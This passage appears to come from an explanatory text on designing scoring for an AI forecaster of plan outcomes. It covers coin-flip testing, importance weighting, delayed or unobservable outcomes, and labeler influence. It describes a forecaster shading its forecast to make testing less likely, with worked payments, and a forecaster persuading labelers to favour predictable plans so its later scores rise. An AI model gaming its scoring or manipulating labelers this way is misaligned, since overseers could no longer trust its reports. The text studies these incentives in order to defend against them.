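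Labeling plan A as better doesn't run it, so the developer can choose which plan to test independently of the label. If a coin flip decides which of the two plans to run on a test copy of the database, the forecaster can't influence which of its forecasts gets checked. The ordinary Brier score then rewards honest forecasts about both plans, without special weights, a utility function or a second forecaster. This is the simplest solution for plans that a developer can test safely.

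The coin flip must not depend on the forecasts unless the payments are adjusted for it. Suppose the developer tests 10% of plans with a forecast of at least 0.9 and 1% of the others. For a plan with a 0.92 chance of success, the expected payment is about −0.0074 for an honest forecast and about −0.0007 for a forecast of 0.89. The false forecast does better because it makes a test less likely. Dividing each payment by the probability of the test removes this advantage, and the expected payments become −0.0736 for the honest forecast and −0.0745 for the false one.

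Other outcomes arrive too late to use in the current training run. If advice takes a year to show results, its score can't help during a run that lasts a few weeks, but the developer can store the forecast and use the outcome to train the next forecaster. Training only on outcomes that arrive early can be misleading, because failures often show sooner than successes. Suppose 80% of plans succeed, and within a week the developer can identify every failure but only a quarter of the successes. Among 100 plans, the developer would then know of 20 failures and 20 successes, and a forecaster trained on those results would learn to predict a 50% chance of success.

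Some outcomes never become known, such as the result of a plan that is unsafe to test because it might release a pathogen, or how a patient would have fared on a treatment they refused. Papers such as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) study how to reward reports that nobody can check. Labelers' later opinions of whether the plan worked can't replace a real outcome, because scoring the forecaster against those opinions also rewards it for predicting labelers' mistakes.

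Labels also affect outcomes indirectly, because they train the policy that writes the next plans. If a forecaster persuades labelers to prefer predictable plans, the policy will write more of them and the forecaster's later scores will rise, even if plans are chosen for testing at random. Scoring each forecast only on its own plan doesn't reward this effect, but choosing between forecasters by their average score over a whole training run does, so developers should compare forecasters on the same fixed set of plans.
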